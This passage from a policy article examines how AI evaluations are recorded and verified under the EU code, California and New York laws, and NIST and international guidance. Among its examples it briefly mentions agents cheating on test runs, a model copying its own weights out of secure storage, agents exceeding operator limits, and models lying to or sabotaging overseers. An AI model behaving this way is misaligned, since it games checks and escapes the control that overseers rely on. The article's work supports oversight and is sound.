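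For each relevant evaluation, the company has to attach at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs. Five transcripts can show what a test looks like and expose a fault that affects most runs, such as a broken tool, but they can easily miss occasional cheating. If an agent cheated in 10% of its runs, five random transcripts would have a 41% chance of including one of them. The AI Office would need 29 transcripts for a 95% chance, or 299 if the agent cheated in 1% of its runs. The Office can ask for more samples. The company also has to add any transcript that materially affects the assessment of a risk, but it can only add those its staff have found.

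The company also draws the sample, so the AI Office has to trust that it is random. It would be better if the company first submitted a hash of every transcript and the Office then picked which ones to read. If the company replaced an awkward transcript after that, the new version wouldn't match the submitted hash.

A signatory normally has to deliver the report by the time it puts the model on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. It can delay the report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It then has to send an interim version immediately, with its reasons for considering the risks acceptable and any developments that change the overall risks. The detailed evaluation results can come later, so customers could be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office sees them.

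Signatories also have to keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and provide it on request. A description is easier to keep than the weights, harness and software needed for a rerun, but much less useful. With only the description, an official who doubted a result in 2034 could read how the company had done the test but couldn't repeat it.

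A company has to publish only a summary of its Model Report, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can remove commercially sensitive details.

### Outside evaluators and the exemption for similar models

The code also requires signatories to bring in independent evaluators and give them enough access, information and time to do the work. Depending on the risk, evaluators could get the model's activations, its written reasoning, earlier test results and a version with few or no safeguards. The code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts or the model's replies without the evaluators' permission. An enclave could enforce many of these requirements.

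A company can do without outside evaluators if it searches for qualified ones, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The code defines an independent evaluator as one that doesn't depend on the company and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. Evaluators also control the publication of their findings, but only within existing confidentiality obligations. Because of that exception, a contract like METR's with OpenAI for GPT-5.6 Sol might satisfy the code even though the public would hear only what the developer allowed.

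Outside testing is also unnecessary for a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the company has already found acceptable. Among other conditions, the new model must not score higher than the reference on any relevant benchmark by more than a negligible margin of error. Ordinary variation between runs makes this rule hard to apply. If the two models were equally capable and the rule allowed no margin, the new model would score higher on any one benchmark about half the time by chance, so it would pass five independent benchmarks only about 3% of the time.

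Signatories also have to add a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error. This margin requires a clearly lower score, whereas the other allows a slightly higher one. A company that uses the exemption should therefore report how many times it ran each benchmark and how much the scores varied. Otherwise the AI Office can't tell whether the new model matched the reference or scored low by chance.

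### Records of incidents

Logs also provide evidence about serious incidents. The code's introduction says that the relevant information may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident, so companies need to record it beforehand. If a model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach, for example by copying its own weights out of secure storage, the company must make a first report within five days of learning of the model's involvement. It must later explain the cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident, and keep the documentation for at least five years.

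US agencies have issued similar advice for incidents during training or testing. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the national standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, gives ten voluntary practices for cases in which an agent takes significant actions without being told to and gets past its operator's limits. One is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. An evaluator that saved only the final score of such a test would have nothing to investigate.

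### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, relies more on publication. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Readers can rarely repeat a test from such a summary. The developer can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger the public, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and keep the full version for five years.

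New York's legislature went further when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. This standard is clearer than the EU code's "detailed description" because a third party can try to follow the record and see where it fails. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it along the lines of California's SB 53. SB 53 has no such requirement, so the rewrite probably removed New York's.

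### Guidance for the people who run the tests

Laws and codes leave most of the practical detail to technical guidance, which in the United States comes mainly from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its draft NIST AI 800-2, published in January 2026, gives advice on choosing and running benchmarks and on analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March and said that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". The guidance is voluntary, and NIST's list of updates showed no final version in early December.

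An international group of government institutes has since built on the draft. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. They completed their first joint guidance in July 2026, as the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports. The document itself, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, is for third-party evaluators that use existing tests. For each run, it asks them to keep:

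- the full log, with every input and output and any interaction with the test environment
- a separate log for the grader, if a language model scored the answers
- the model's version and the provider that served it
- the commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the evaluation code
- the relevant settings, including the prompt template, temperature, reasoning effort and scoring rules
- a label for the purpose of the run, such as debugging, tuning or the final test

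The provider matters because two companies can run the same open-weight model differently. One might compress the weights or allow less text, which would lower the model's score. The label helps distinguish the run that counts from earlier attempts, which workflow managers don't do by themselves. The guidance also asks evaluators to record each change they make to a prompt or rubric, why they made it, and how it affected the results.

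The table compares this guidance and the EU's Model Report with the list of things a stranger would need to check the 12% figure:

| Needed for a rerun | EU Model Report | International guidance |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model | a description of each version on the market | version and provider |
| Prompts | a description of the tasks, the system prompt, and at least five samples | every input and the prompt templates |
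| Rest of the harness | how the company drew out the model's abilities | relevant settings and a log of interactions |
| Seeds | not named | not named |
| Scoring code | a description of the scoring | commit hash, scoring settings and the grader's log |
| Software and hardware | not named | any known details of how the provider runs the model |
| Runs left out | all results relevant to the risks | purpose of each run, and settings tried and discarded |

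The Model Report alone would not be enough for a rerun, though a company could fill most of the gaps by giving the AI Office its code and data, as the glossary suggests. The international guidance produces a much better record, but the evaluator keeps it. The guidance doesn't ask evaluators to hash their logs or give a copy to anyone else, so an outsider would have to trust that the files are complete and unaltered.

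### Tuning on one set of questions and reporting on another

Evaluators often adjust a prompt several times to get a model's best performance. If they choose the prompt that scores highest on the same questions they report, some of the improvement will be luck. The international guidance calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets:

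1. a few questions, perhaps two to five, for getting to know the model's behaviour
2. typically 70–80% of the questions for tuning the prompt and settings
3. the remaining 20–30% for the final score, which the evaluators don't look at during tuning

With 200 questions, an evaluator might use 4 to explore, 146 to tune and 50 for the final score. This removes the bias that could inflate the score, but makes the score less precise. In the earlier example, a test of 200 items with one attempt each had a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. With 50 items of the same kind, it is 6.9 points, and five attempts per item reduce it only to 4.9. The guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of questions in each set matters more, so an evaluator with thousands of questions could reserve most of them for the final score.

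The guidance also advises evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This can help reveal whether a provider is serving a faulty copy of the model, for example from a badly configured server. But evaluators who look for errors only when their scores differ from the developer's will tend to find reasons to agree with the developer. They should save the first result along with the corrected one, and read some transcripts from runs whose scores matched.

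The guidance also mentions preregistration, in which researchers agree on their method and goals before collecting data. For an AI evaluation, this means writing and approving the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before the team gets access to the model. It serves the same purpose as the lock-down that the Institute of Medicine recommended for cancer tests.

### What the guidance leaves out

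The international document deals mainly with tests of what a model can do, in which software or another model marks the answers. It excludes:

- tests of safeguards, including automated refusal tests
- tests of agents
- tests of propensity, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- assessments that need specialists, such as whether a model works at a professional level
- uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something compared with, say, searching the internet
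- open-world evaluations, an emerging field

It also leaves out how to build a new evaluation and how to interpret the results.

Many of the tests behind safety claims are on that out-of-scope list, including the 200-request refusal test in the earlier example, METR's time horizons and the Cybench hacking challenges. Tests of whether a model lies or sabotages its overseers are also out of scope, because they measure propensity. The guidance doesn't cover interpretability studies either, so it has no advice on reporting how often a feature reappears under new seeds.

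The network notes that much of its advice also applies to agents, so this gap is smaller than it seems. An evaluator can save an agent's log and a commit hash in the same way. But agent tests also need a record of the tools, the time and memory limits, and the state of the practice environment. The network refers readers to other documents for these, including NIST AI 800-2 and a protocol from METR.

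On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced draft guidance on uplift studies, with comments open until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence.

### Templates for reporting

Even when an evaluator keeps good records, readers may have trouble finding what they need. Leaderboards, company blogs and research papers present results in incompatible formats and often leave out details needed to interpret them. A template makes omissions easy to see because any missing detail leaves a blank field.

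STREAM, a 2025 template for the chemical and biological tests in companies' model reports, lists the details a reader needs to judge how rigorous each test was. Audit Cards, another 2025 template, describe the circumstances of an audit, such as who the auditors were, what access they had, and what protected the integrity of the process. The Audit Cards paper found that most of the evaluation reports it examined left out important context, including auditors' conflicts of interest.

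In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry ministry, ISED, proposes a similar minimum for all evaluators to report: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends a confidence interval for nearly every score. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, so a rival model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

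ISED also warns that rigid templates could encourage gaming. A company could fill in every field of a form about a weak test, much as a valid BioCompute Object can describe an unsound analysis. Empty fields are evidence of a problem, but someone who understands the subject still has to assess what the company wrote in the others.

### Keeping dangerous details secret

Companies and evaluators object that full disclosure could help people build weapons or get around a model's safeguards, and that published questions can leak into the training data of later models.

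ISED's answer is to give different readers different amounts of detail. For a test of whether a model helps people to make a pathogen, its approach might work like this:

| Reader | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The public | the purpose, a general account of the method, how the evaluators built and checked the questions, perhaps some harmless invented examples, and the results with their uncertainty |
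| Trusted bodies, such as government institutes | the sensitive questions and methods, where they have a legitimate need for them |
| The developer | detailed findings, including ways around the safeguards, so that it can fix them |

This answers most of the objection. Secrecy is a reason to limit who can repeat a test, but not to exclude everyone outside the company. The same idea underlies the AI Office's right to an unredacted Model Report and the confidential panel that Vishwarupe and colleagues want for conference papers.

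Leaked questions are harder to deal with, because even a trusted developer has a reason to train on them. ISED suggests that independent bodies hold back part of each test. If a model scored 80% on the published questions and 60% on several hundred unpublished ones of the same kind and difficulty, its developer had probably trained it on the published set or something close to it. Because developers can use published questions to generate similar training data, ISED thinks evaluators would have to withhold a large share of each test, though how large is still unsettled.

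An enclave could let outsiders run the withheld questions without showing them to the developer. NIST's updates include a research agreement between its AI standards centre and OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software was used in the Gemini pilot.

### Costs for small evaluators

Small organisations may not have the resources to do everything on these lists. The international network acknowledges this and leaves open which practices such organisations should prioritise, and whether a version of an evaluation that needs fewer resources counts as good practice.

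Keeping records is one of the cheaper items. In the Cybench example, 400 attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens each could use a billion tokens, which would cost $5,000 at an assumed price of $5 per million. The text would take up about 4 gigabytes at most and cost a few cents a month to store. Repeating attempts, checking the grader against human judgement, and spending hours reading transcripts cost much more.

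A small evaluator should save the full logs, the settings and the commit hash from the start, even if it has money for only one attempt per question. It can read the transcripts later or leave that to someone else, but it can't recover any it failed to save once the provider has withdrawn the model. It can then report a wide confidence interval and share the logs with a better-funded group.

### Claims too vague to check

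The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra has raised the more basic objection that companies seldom make claims precise enough to verify. Complete logs don't solve this problem. If a company says its model "does not significantly increase" the risk of a cyberattack, an outsider could reproduce every test and still not know whether the results support the statement, because nobody has defined a significant increase.

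A company might make a claim that an evaluator could check, such as: "With a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, this version completed 12% of our 200 tasks, averaged over five attempts at each. Before the test, we decided to delay release if the result reached 20%." Someone with the tasks and access to the model could try to reproduce the 12%. A dated record of the plan would show whether the company had moved the threshold. Other experts could dispute whether 20% was a sensible limit or whether the tasks resembled real attacks.

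To test a claim, an evaluator has to know which statement to test and what result would count against it. More access, even to the weights, the logs and the company's offices, would not make a vague claim testable.

The EU code requires some precision from companies. In the Model Report, a signatory must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, including its safety margins, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must update the report if one of those conditions occurs. For the hacking test, a condition might be that customers gain access to a tool that the model lacked during testing. An official could check this from public information on the day the tool came out, without rerunning anything.
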